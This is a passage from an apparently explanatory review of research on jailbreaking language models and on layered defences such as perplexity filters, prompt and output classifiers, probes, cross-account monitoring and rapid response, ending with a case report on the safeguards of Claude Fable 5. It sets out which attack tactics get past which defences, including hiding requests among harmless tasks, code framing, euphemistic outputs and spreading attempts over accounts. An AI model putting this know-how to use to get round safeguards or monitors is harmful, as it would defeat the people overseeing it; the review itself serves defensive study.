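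But an old attack fails only if the developer has acted against it. The public prompt for DeepSeek-V3.2 had been circulating since that model was current, and it still worked every time on V4-Pro. It resembled the old DAN prompts that claimed to run the model in a developer mode. The contrast is therefore probably due mainly to differences between the models, with an attack's age mattering most where a company trains against known attacks. To separate the effects of model and age, researchers would need to send the same old and newly written role-play prompts to both groups of models and use one judge for all the answers.

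### Capability or investment?

Davies argues that progress against jailbreaks has come mainly from targeted investment by companies, in separate classifiers and in extra training, rather than from smarter models. When Davies started working on jailbreaks, some people expected smarter models to understand manipulation well enough to resist it. In a competition that the institute ran with the security company Grey Swan AI, models that scored higher on graduate-level science questions were somewhat harder to break. But this trend was weak compared with the roughly 40-fold increase in time between the two models released six months apart, which Davies attributes to the targeted investment.

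The strongest evidence for this view is that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harms. The model's general capability was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the gap. Biological requests might take longer partly because a useful answer has to be more detailed and accurate. But companies have also concentrated their safeguards on this area, which fits Davies's explanation.

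FAR.AI's results support the same conclusion. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences, and argues that known defences exist for every weakness it found. In biology, the expert's attacks found ten universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.3, while Grok 4.5 had none. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3. A general gain in capability would be unlikely to produce such an uneven change. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot describes as a rival to the best US models at coding, also shows that capability is not enough.

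None of these sources measures investment directly. Companies don't publish what they spend on safeguards, and it would be circular to infer high spending from good results. More capable models also tend to get more investment, because the companies with the most dangerous models have the most reason to protect them. The weak trend in the competition could therefore be due to investment. A cleaner test would give models of different sizes the same safety training and classifiers, then compare how long red-teamers needed to break them.

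Chua and colleagues' work on Llama 3.1 comes close to such a test, although they used a fixed attack and no classifiers. Without their extra training, the larger of the two versions was more vulnerable to requests hidden in program code, but with it, the larger version was slightly safer than the smaller one. In this case, whether the more capable model was safer depended on the training.

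## Tests of single defences against each tactic

A released product combines trained refusals with classifiers that the company rarely describes in full, so a red-teamer who gets past it learns little about which part failed. To find out, researchers add one defence at a time to a model and repeat the same attacks.

### What each defence examines

A word filter is cheap but misses misspellings, ciphers and stories that avoid the listed words. A related filter measures perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the text hard to predict:

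perplexity = exp(−average of ln p over all tokens)

Here p is the probability that the model assigned to each token based on the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. For a string of random characters, it might run into the thousands. A perplexity filter should therefore catch many ciphers, as well as the strings that attack software finds by trial and error. It should miss role-play and requests that state a false purpose, because attackers write these in ordinary prose.

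Other defences change the prompt before the model reads it. Some decode or paraphrase it. Others make several copies, alter random characters in each, and go by the majority of the model's responses. If an attack survives such changes 30% of the time, it will succeed on a majority of five copies only 16% of the time. But an attack that survives 90% of the time, as a simple story might, will succeed on a majority 99% of the time. Voting therefore helps only against attacks that depend on exact wording. A self-reminder leaves the user's words alone and adds an instruction to answer safely, which competes with the attacker's instructions.

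A prompt classifier learns from examples of harmful and harmless prompts. Yin and colleagues point out that these classifiers work best on attacks that resemble their training examples, and that broadening their coverage can lead to more false refusals. They would probably recognise a well-known template such as DAN but miss a new disguise.

Refusal training should fail on unfamiliar kinds of prompt and on prompts that give the model strong reasons to comply, as Wei and colleagues' theory predicts. An output classifier should catch harmful answers obtained through a story or a false purpose, but miss answers written in a private code and harmful details in an answer that looks respectable.

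### Eight defences in 2025

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried 17 attacks on nine models in *JailbreakRadar*, an early broad test of these expectations. They then tested eight defences against the 16 attacks that alter the prompt. No defence stopped every attack. The table shows average success rates for six of the attacks.

| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | Prompt Guard | Llama Guard 3 | All eight defences |
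|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, an old role-play prompt | 62% | 62% | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| LAA, a template improved by random search | 87% | 87% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Base64 | 16% | 16% | 16% | 3% | 2% |
| Translation into Zulu | 30% | 4% | 29% | 24% | 4% |
| DrAttack, which uses harmless-looking synonyms | 63% | 63% | 57% | 41% | 36% |
| TAP, in which a model keeps revising the prompt | 65% | 65% | 59% | 38% | 19% |

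Prompt Guard, a small prompt classifier from Meta, stopped the familiar templates completely but had no effect on Base64. The perplexity filter stopped most of the Zulu prompts and nothing else in the table. Surprisingly, it missed Base64, which looks nothing like ordinary prose. Morse code also got past a similar filter in Maskey and colleagues' tests, so perplexity filters do not reliably catch encodings.

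An attack's success against an undefended model is a poor guide to its success against a defended one. LAA's success rate was 22 percentage points higher than TAP's without a defence, but with Prompt Guard, LAA never succeeded and TAP still succeeded 59% of the time. Chu and colleagues explain that attacks built from well-known templates are easy to detect because they resemble one another, whereas TAP generates more varied and natural prompts.

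The success rates are probably too high, because the tests used the 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues later criticised. The drop each defence caused is more informative. The newest of the nine models dates from 2024.

### The same classifier before and after the model

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 15 newer and older defences. They gave each attack a fixed number of attempts per request, from 5 to 80 depending on the attack, and counted a request as broken if any attempt succeeded. These are their results for 100 requests to GPT-3.5. Because the number of attempts differs between attacks, the figures can be compared within each column but not across them.

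| Defence | Strange suffix | Instructions not to refuse | Request among harmless tasks | Request rewritten by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 92% | 100% | 95% |
| Perplexity filter | 2% | 92% | 100% | 96% |
| Self-reminder | 3% | 69% | 98% | 94% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 71% | 0% | 59% | 96% |
| WildGuard, reading the prompt | 3% | 2% | 26% | 72% |
| WildGuard, reading prompt and answer | 20% | 6% | 60% | 35% |
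| Llama Guard 3, reading prompt and answer | 17% | 3% | 97% | 41% |

As before, the perplexity filter stopped only strange-looking text, and the new version of Prompt Guard missed requests that a model had rewritten.

The classifier WildGuard got better at catching rewritten requests when it read the answer as well as the prompt, but worse at catching requests placed among harmless tasks. The second result is surprising because an answer classifier can, in principle, find a harmful passage wherever it appears. The harmless parts of a long answer may dilute the evidence, as they do in a long prompt. With Llama Guard 3, repeated attempts raised the share of requests among harmless tasks that got through from 74%, when the attacker tried each of three templates once, to 97% after 36 attempts.

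The defences also differ in how much they harm ordinary answers. Luo and Han had a judge model compare answers to harmless instructions with a reference model's answers. Prompt Guard 2 reduced the average score by 0.8%, the perplexity filter by 8.9%, and WildGuard applied to the prompt by 9.6%. The perplexity filter lowered the score almost as much as WildGuard but stopped far fewer attacks.

Luo and Han also tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 with no defence beyond refusal training. Plain requests succeeded 7% of the time on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude. Three old persona prompts, including DAN and AIM, succeeded at most 1% of the time, which Luo and Han attribute to safety training against fixed personas. Translating requests into nine languages never worked on either model. But hiding the request among harmless tasks worked 98% of the time on GPT-4o and 60% on Claude, and presenting it as a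 code-completion task worked 97% of the time on GPT-4o and 24% on Claude.

The defence tests used old models, partly because attacks on them succeed often enough for a defence to make a visible difference. In trial runs on the leading commercial models, almost no attacks succeeded.

### Inferring hidden defences from behaviour

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju tried to locate the weak points of commercial systems without access to their filters. They modelled each system as a series of four checkpoints. Two check the input, one for suspicious wording and one for harmful intent, and the other two do the same for the output. They wrote 13 techniques, each aimed at one checkpoint, and used them to disguise 81 harmful requests. Together with the undisguised requests, these made 3,312 test cases across GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The success rates in the table count partial leaks as partial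 successes.

| Checkpoint and techniques | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: plain request | 7% | 7% | 21% |
| Input wording: altered letters, split text, euphemisms | 10% | 8% | 22% |
| Input intent: false purposes and fiction | 62% | 45% | 72% |
| Output wording: unusual formats and euphemistic answers | 87% | 51% | 78% |
| Output intent: questions about detecting or investigating the act | 82% | 80% | 78% |

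Averaged over the models, the weighted rate was 13% for techniques aimed at input wording and 72% to 79% for those aimed at the output. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju conclude that output defences are the weakest.

The partial credit makes a great difference. Only 22.6% of all responses were full answers, but the weighted success rate was 52.7%:

| Response | Share of responses | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
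| Complete refusal | 28.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal that reveals some details | 7.0% | 1/3 | 2.3 points |
| Most of what the user asked for | 41.7% | 2/3 | 27.8 points |
| Full answer | 22.6% | 1 | 22.6 points |
| Total | 100% | | 52.7% |

More than half of the weighted score comes from answers that gave most of what the user asked for. If these counted as complete successes and the smaller leaks as failures, the rate would be 64.3%. The scoring method matters most for requests that used false purposes or fiction. GPT-5 fully answered only 7% of those requests, but its weighted rate was 62%.

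It is doubtful that these figures identify the weakest checkpoint. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju call their pipeline an abstraction, since safety training affects how a model handles both the prompt and the answer. From outside, a trained refusal can look the same as a filter blocking the request. The low rate for altered wording therefore doesn't show that the companies have strong word filters. On all three models, altering letters and splitting text both worked slightly less often than asking plainly. If a word filter had been stopping the plain requests, hiding the words should have helped. More likely, the models read the altered text and detected the trick, as when Claude's reply identified the attempt to break the request into parts.

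The techniques aimed at the output also include a false purpose, so their success can't be attributed to weak output checks alone. On Claude, adding an unusual format and euphemisms to a false purpose raised the weighted rate only from 45% to 51%. Claude's rate also varied greatly by format, at 74% when the prompt asked for a list of components and 24% when it asked for a comparison table. All of these prompts asked for euphemisms, so a filter for harmful words in the answer would not easily explain the gap. Claude may have been more likely to flag one kind of request as suspicious.

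The highest rates may include proper answers that were counted as leaks. A question about how to detect identity theft, for example, is a different request from one about how to commit it, and honest users ask it too. The judge model was given the category of harm but not the original request, and the study had no matching set of legitimate questions. The judge was also Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models under test, although its verdicts agreed with human labels on 91% of a sample of 100.

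The results show that false purposes and changes of task work far better on these models than altered spelling. To find where the defences failed, researchers would have to send the same prompts to a system whose filters they could switch on and off separately. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju did not test whether a classifier such as Llama Guard would have caught their successful attacks.

### A defence that inserts punctuation

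Many jailbreaks depend on exact wording, so small changes may break them while leaving honest questions readable. *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence based on this idea, which inserts punctuation marks at chosen points in every prompt. The researchers searched for good positions and characters using genetic programming, which repeatedly combines and alters the best rules found so far. They tested the resulting rule on 33 open-weight models with 22 attacks. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (no answer, or an unrelated one) to 10 (full compliance).

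The defence worked best against ciphers and against attacks that surround the request with misleading context. The median score fell from 9 to 2 for one cipher attack and from 9 to 3 for an attack that uses invented citations. An attack that uses random search to find an effective suffix was much harder to stop, and its median score fell only from 10 to 8. Across all attacks, the share of answers scoring at least 8 fell from 49.8% to 26.9%.

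Extra punctuation may explain the result for ciphers simply by making the coded message harder to read, since a useless answer gets a low score whether or not the model recognised any harm. Garbling the message still stops the attack, but it would also spoil harmless ciphers. The researchers measured the rule's side effects only on short questions in plain language, so their results don't show how it affects puzzles, program code or long documents.

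Reš and colleagues compared their method with three others for each pairing of model and attack, using

combined score = fall in the score for harmful requests + change in the score for harmless questions

| Defence | Harmful requests | Harmless questions | Best combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.65 | 8.62 | – |
| AlcaTRAz | 4.48 | 8.35 | 73.4% of pairings |
| RA-LLM, which drops random parts of the prompt | 5.52 | 8.28 | 23.5% |
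| Goal Prioritization, which adds safety instructions | 5.98 | 5.70 | 3.0% |
| Llama Guard | 1.30 | 1.10 | 0.1% |

RA-LLM won mainly where AlcaTRAz was weakest, including on random search. Llama Guard stopped by far the most attacks but came last because it also blocked nearly all the harmless questions. That is hard to reconcile with other tests, such as Luo and Han's comparison, in which Llama Guard 3 reduced the quality of harmless answers by only 4.1%. Reš and colleagues acknowledge that their result may depend on their thresholds and implementation. A better-adjusted Llama Guard would probably let more attacks through, but it might still beat AlcaTRAz on the combined score.

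The researchers also tested their own method under favourable conditions. They developed the rule using the same 22 attack methods they tested it on, though with different harmful requests, and used the same judge to guide the search and score the results. The test therefore shows that the rule works on new requests that use those methods, but gives little evidence about other methods. They did not compare the learned rule with randomly inserted punctuation, which might work nearly as well.

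### When the attacker adapts to the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The defences included added instructions, extra training and separate classifiers. In the original tests, attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Over 500 people also took part in a red-teaming competition. Together they beat every defence on a selected set of tasks, while an automated search succeeded on 69% of those tasks.

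Most of the 12 defences target prompt injection, but two target jailbreaks. One adds protective text to the prompt, and the other, Circuit Breakers, trains the model to resist attacks. The adapted attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time against both. Automated attacks rarely beat Circuit Breakers in Li and colleagues' earlier tests, where it is labelled RR. Better automated attacks have therefore removed much of the protection it seemed to offer.

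Defences that read a model's internal state have the same weakness. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites work by Bailey and colleagues in which attackers searched for prompts that produced both a harmful answer and activations that looked harmless. These attacks consistently got past the leading defences of this kind.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a great deal of computing power and, in the tests of classifiers, showed them the classifier's confidence score. An outsider attacking a commercial product would rarely have that score. The results show that the defences can be beaten, but not how difficult this would be in ordinary use. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful for stopping less skilled attackers.

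*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* compares static and adaptive attacks more closely, using Vicuna 7B, an old and weakly protected model. A filter for improbable text blocked all 100 prompts with a fixed strange suffix, but none of the prompts that attack software built from fluent sentences. The fluent attack succeeded 74% of the time without a defence, 72% with the filter, 65% with voting over altered copies, and 3% with a large safety classifier. A different attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, succeeded against the classifier 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search effort. A defence that works against one adaptive attack may therefore do much worse against another.

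These re-tests cast more doubt on low success rates than on high ones. If a fixed prompt gets past a defence 97% of the time, the weakness is real, and a cleverer attacker could only raise that rate. But although Prompt Guard stopped every copy of AIM in Chu and colleagues' test, an attacker who saw the block could rewrite the scene and try again. Luo and Han chose their attacks by how well they worked on undefended models, and Reš and colleagues used fixed prompts, so neither study shows how well its best defence would hold up against someone trying to defeat it. The rankings could also change, since a defence that does well against known attacks may be easy to evade once an attacker knows how it works.

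One simple defence did hold against adaptive attacks, though on a much easier problem. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports no leaks in 15,000 attempts to extract secrets from a model when a filter checked each answer for the exact secret text. The filter worked regardless of the story or false purpose in the prompt, because it only had to find a short list of strings. No such list exists for harmful instructions, which a model can word in countless ways. The filter wouldn't work for the detective-novel assistant either, because the murderer's name will appear in harmless answers about the dinner or the library, and the assistant can reveal the murderer without using the name.

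## Combining layers: the arithmetic of defence in depth and the results of classifier systems

None of the single defences stopped every tactic. Defence in depth combines several safeguards so that one may catch what another misses. In the Swiss cheese model, a common way to picture this, each safeguard is a slice with holes, and harm gets through only where the holes line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which safeguards that fail independently all fail at once only 1 time in 10 billion, which is the rate for five safeguards that each fail 1% of the time. If those five always failed on the same occasions, the rate would be 1 in 100, the same as for one safeguard.

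### How miss rates multiply

An attack that meets three layers in turn gets past all of them with probability

P(all miss) = P(1 misses) × P(2 misses, given that 1 missed) × P(3 misses, given that 1 and 2 missed)

If each layer misses 10% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, the result is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Layers that share a blind spot let through many more attacks than layers that fail independently. Suppose 5% of attacks use a cipher that none of three layers can decode, and each layer also misses enough of the other attacks, at random, to bring its total miss rate to 10%. Layer 2 then misses 53% of what layer 1 missed, and layer 3 misses 95% of what both missed. The stack lets through 0.10 × 0.53 × 0.95, or about 5% of attacks, which is fifty times the 0.1% that independent layers would let through. A developer who tested each layer separately would measure a 10% miss rate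 whether or not the layers shared a blind spot.

For two layers that receive the same prompts, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* gives the formula

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. With two miss rates of 10%, both layers miss 1% of attacks if ρ is 0, 5.5% if it is 0.5 and 10% if it is 1. Adding a correlated layer still helps, provided it catches something the other one misses.

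In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured such overlaps for safeguards on AI agents, using 560 actions that a safeguard should block. One safeguard was a set of 174 rules that match text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair | Each misses alone | Both miss, if unrelated | Both missed, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
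| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Each judge missed about half of what the other missed. Some actions are hard for any judge, but by Yang's estimates this explains only 32% to 62% of the overlap.

A layer's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added to the other layers. Extra patterns for cloud services cut the rules' misses by a fifth, but caught nothing that panels of three judges had missed. However, no attacker was trying to avoid the rules in these tests. The rules missed 53% of cases from an area they weren't written for, and someone who knew the rules could word an action so that it matched none of them.

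*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* did use adaptive attacks, against seven layers around Vicuna 7B. The table shows how often the fluent attack succeeded and how often the system failed to answer 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Safety classifier alone | 3% | 26% |
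| The other six layers | 57% | 82% |
| All seven layers | 2% | 83% |

The classifier provided nearly all the protection. Adding the other six layers made no measurable difference to how many attacks succeeded, but more than tripled refusals.

The full stack performed worse than separate tests of its layers had predicted. Those tests suggested that 47% of attacks would succeed against the six layers, and that all seven would refuse 60% of harmless prompts. The full stack refused 23 harmless prompts that no layer had refused alone, partly because some layers change the prompt or the instructions before the model answers. These harmless prompts were difficult, so the refusal rates are weak evidence of how commercial systems behave. But the experiment shows why developers need to test the assembled system.

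The six weaker layers mostly failed on the same requests. The undefended model also failed on mostly the same requests in two separate runs of the attack, which suggests that much of the overlap arose because some requests are easy to get answered whatever the defence.

### Choosing a tactic and trying again

A single miss rate for each layer also hides differences between tactics. The figures below are invented. Each is the share of attacks that a layer misses, out of those that got past the layers to its left.

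| Tactic | Input classifier | Trained refusals | Output classifier | Gets past all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 30% | 60% | 5% | 0.9% |
| Misdirection | 60% | 50% | 40% | 12% |
| Encoding | 80% | 10% | 30% | 2.4% |

On a benchmark with equal numbers of each tactic, attacks would succeed 5.1% of the time. An attacker who discovers that misdirection works best will use only that tactic and succeed 12% of the time. Halving the output classifier's misses on misdirection would halve this attacker's success rate, while halving the input classifier's misses on role-play would improve the benchmark result slightly but have no effect on this attacker.

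An attack that combined the tactics without weakening any of them could do better still. It would face the highest miss rate in each column, for an overall miss rate of 80% × 60% × 40%, or about 19%.

Repetition helps the attacker too. If each attempt independently has a 12% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 72%. Even at 0.1% per attempt, the chance over a thousand attempts is 63%. Attacks also differ in how quickly their success rate grows with the number of attempts, according to *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), so the attack most likely to succeed on one attempt may not be the most likely to succeed over a hundred.

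A limit on attempts is therefore another layer of defence. If a company suspended an account after five blocked attempts, the attacker's chances in these two examples would fall to 47% and 0.5%.

Harmless requests also have to get through every layer. If each of three layers wrongly blocks 2% of them and the errors are unrelated, the system blocks 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%. If all three layers block the same requests, the system blocks only 2%. Layers that make different mistakes are better at stopping attacks, but they also block more harmless requests.

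### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are an unusually well-documented layered system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation. The researchers start with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what the classifiers should block and allow. The chemistry rules forbid help with obtaining restricted chemicals but allow explanations of household ones. A language model without safety training writes examples of both forbidden and allowed requests and answers. Software then translates, paraphrases and disguises these examples, and a model generates further attacks. The researchers train an input classifier and an output classifier on the results. To cover a new danger, they can change the rules and generate new examples.

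The best-known results come from two versions of Anthropic's classifier system. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours looking for one method that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports described a method that got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, far too much for a real product.

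A later version was practical to deploy. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. This version cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. That test used static, software-generated attacks, including disguises left out of the classifiers' training. The people in the 4,720-hour test had attacked the earlier prototype.

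Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer of the prototype contributed, using a random sample of the red-teamers' prompts. The last column is calculated from their rounded success rates.

| System | Attack success rate | Share that got past the added layer |
|---|---|---|
| Model without safety training | 16% | – |
| With safety training | 14% | 88% |
| With an input classifier as well | 2% | 14% |
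| With an output classifier as well | 0.5% | 25% |

Even the unguarded model scored low, probably because the red-teamers had changed many questions so much that the answers no longer contained what the marking scheme required. The output classifier missed a quarter of the attacks that had got past everything else. Sharma and colleagues do not report its miss rate on all the attacks, which is also needed to tell whether it tends to miss the same attacks as the input classifier.

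Partial protection may be worth more when a harmful project takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which a step succeeds 95% of the time with a full answer and 50% of the time with half the detail. Their most successful red-teamer got full answers to six of the ten questions, so they assume that an attacker gets a full answer to 60% of the steps and half the detail for the rest. Each step then succeeds with probability

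0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%

Over 20 steps, the chance of completing the project is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, with an unguarded model and 0.77²⁰, or 0.5%, with the guarded one. This calculation treats the steps as independent and leaves out the chance to correct a mistake by asking again, so it probably overstates the benefit of the safeguards.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a later public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and even those who already had seven answers took three hours or more to get the last.

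### The January 2026 system

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier because attackers had learned to scatter requests and disguise answers. It cost 50% more to run, so they then looked for a cheaper design. In the final system, a linear probe checks every exchange as the model writes. It passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a separate exchange classifier, and the system decides by a weighted score:

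final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

This arrangement is called a cascade. When any layer can block a request by itself, the layers' miss rates multiply and their false refusal rates add up. In a cascade, by contrast, a harmless request that the probe flags gets another check before the system refuses it, but an attack that the probe doesn't flag never reaches the classifier. The designers can therefore set the probe to flag requests liberally. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. This fits Yang's result that dissimilar safeguards combine best.

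Four systems were compared by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities that red-teamers found in each. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if the attack got the system to answer more than five of the eight target questions.

| System | Vulnerabilities | Attempts | Relative cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
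| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no attack got the system to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

One vulnerability is too few to show that this system is the most robust. At the rate for the separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would uncover 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of finding at most one. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the rewards and half of the questions between campaigns. The saving in computing is much clearer. Anthropic says the final system needs about 1% as much computing as running Claude Opus 4.

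Anthropic also reports an 87% fall in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper, but when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design, it refused only 0.073% of traffic. Compared with that rebuilt version, refusals fell by about a third. Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable increase in refusals for chemistry questions, so a chemist may be refused far more often than the average user.

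Whether testers find a universal jailbreak also depends on who the testers are. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The UK AI Security Institute later got past both Constitutional Classifiers and GPT-5's input classifier with a fully automated method. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that in April 2026 the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours.

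### Watching many requests and repairing quickly

The institute's automated attack is hard to stop in any single exchange, but it sets off many flags during development. The institute therefore recommends monitoring batches of requests as well. If ordinary users trigger a block once in 2,000 messages, an account with 20 blocks in 200 messages stands out. A chemist might also trigger many blocks, so the company should review such an account before suspending it.

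An attacker can spread the attempts over several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tested a monitor that compares related requests from different users. It caught 65.8% of misuse while wrongly flagging 1.47% of harmless traffic. At the same false-alarm rate, the best monitor that judged each context alone caught 55%. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) reports that defences that group similar requests can still fail, because attackers can exploit the grouping method.

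*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that creating and switching accounts may itself look unusual. It suggests stronger identity or payment checks, which would make each new account harder to get.

Once a company discovers a jailbreak, the damage depends on how fast it can respond. *Rapid Response* (2024) studied a method in which a language model writes many variants of a reported jailbreak and developers train the safety classifier on them. Anthropic tried this on about 16,000 prompts from its red-teaming. Training on variants of the earlier half cut the success rate of the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Making a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took another hour or two, though deployment could take days. The later prompts came from the same campaign, so they may have resembled the earlier ones more than a new attack would. The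 new classifier also wrongly flagged 21.5% of a set of advanced biology questions, up from 17.9%.

A simple formula shows what speed is worth:

share of time exposed = repair time ÷ (repair time + time until the next jailbreak)

If repairs take 2 days and the next public jailbreak appears 18 days later, users can exploit the system 10% of the time. Halving the repair time lowers this to about 5%, as does doubling the wait for the next jailbreak. Anthropic predicted in 2025 that highly effective public jailbreaks for its guarded models would be available at most one day in every five to ten. This calculation covers only jailbreaks that the company learns about, so Anthropic pays for reports and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets.

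CNAS lists possible responses other than retraining a classifier, including restricting access to users with verified identities and, for the most serious cases, withdrawing the model.

### What each tactic requires

The best layer to add depends on what the existing layers miss. The table combines evidence on single tactics with evidence on shared failures.

| Tactic | What the defence must do | Layers likely to fail together | What may still catch the attack |
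|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Decode the text, and judge it before and after decoding | Classifiers that can't read the code | A classifier that reads the decoded prompt and answer together |
| Role-play | Judge the content apart from the story | Prompt filters and trained refusals | An output classifier, or a probe for harm |
| Misdirection | Use the conversation history and the user's identity | All layers that judge one exchange at a time | Monitoring across conversations, and access controls |

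Cleaning up the text protects against only some forms of encoding. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an input layer that removes stray characters and corrects obvious typing errors. This layer would undo altered spelling but leave a cipher intact, and every classifier after it would have the same trouble reading the message.

Because a probe uses the model's activations, it may fail on some of the same attacks as the model. In Chua and colleagues' measurements, personas left the harm signal in the prompt, so a probe for that signal should catch many role-play attacks that trained refusals miss. Program code suppressed the signal, so the probe might fail along with the refusals, at least until the model begins its answer and the signal returns.

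Adding more classifiers of the same kind would help least against misdirection. When a request is split across several messages, classifiers that check one message at a time all lack the same evidence, however accurate they are. Anthropic also vets some organisations by hand and exempts them from its classifiers, a form of access control that reduces false refusals for legitimate work. It then has to watch for stolen access keys, because anyone using one would also be exempt.

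Software errors can defeat layered defences whatever jailbreak tactic is used. During the test of Anthropic's prototype, a bug let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer, and a more accurate classifier would not have prevented this.

### Why open-weight models lose the outer layers

A company can put classifiers, monitoring and account checks around a model only where it controls the service. People who download the weights can run the model without any of these, leaving only the trained refusals, whose rates are in the middle column of the invented table. If those rates stayed the same, the attack success rate would rise from 0.9% to 60% for role-play, from 12% to 50% for misdirection and from 2.4% to 10% for encoding.

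Refusals are also easier to remove from open-weight models, since anyone with the weights can retrain the model or edit its activations. Davies reports that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. The comparison is between different models, so weaker safety training in the open-weight ones may explain part of that gap.

A company that hosts an open-weight model can add its own classifiers and keep logs, but an attacker can use another host or a private copy.

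## A case report: the layered safeguards of Claude Fable 5 in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and controlled every layer around it. The model has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5 but different safeguards. Only a small group of organisations that defend important software could use Mythos 5. Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the underlying model could make cyberattacks much easier and cheaper, so the public version had to withstand long and skilled attempts to misuse it.

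Besides refusal training, Fable 5 had new classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request in the chat product, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead and the user saw a notice. On cybersecurity tests, Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic also kept all traffic for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. It vetted security organisations before giving them access to Mythos 5, and planned a similar programme for biologists.

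### What testers found before the release

Participants in an external bug bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Another outside tester sent harmful cybersecurity requests as single messages, both plainly and with 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. The 11 old jailbreaks that Hall reported as working on Fable 5 may have concerned other subjects, where the model's own refusals were the only safeguard.

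The UK AI Security Institute got further, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card on LessWrong. The institute needed a few hours to get an answer to a single request for help with a cyberattack. Two days into its testing, it had extended the method to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Trajectory Labs succeeded on individual tasks but found no method that generalised, and two other firms failed completely.

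Anthropic described the institute's result as progress towards a universal jailbreak, and called breaking its cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Two days is an improvement, since the institute had completely broken earlier systems within hours. But it is short compared with the 1,000 hours in which the bounty hunters found nothing, which again shows how much the result depends on who does the testing. Neither the launch post nor CNAS, which gives a similar account, reports how many kinds of task the institute's method unlocked, so it is unclear how close the method came to a universal jailbreak.

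### From launch to redeployment

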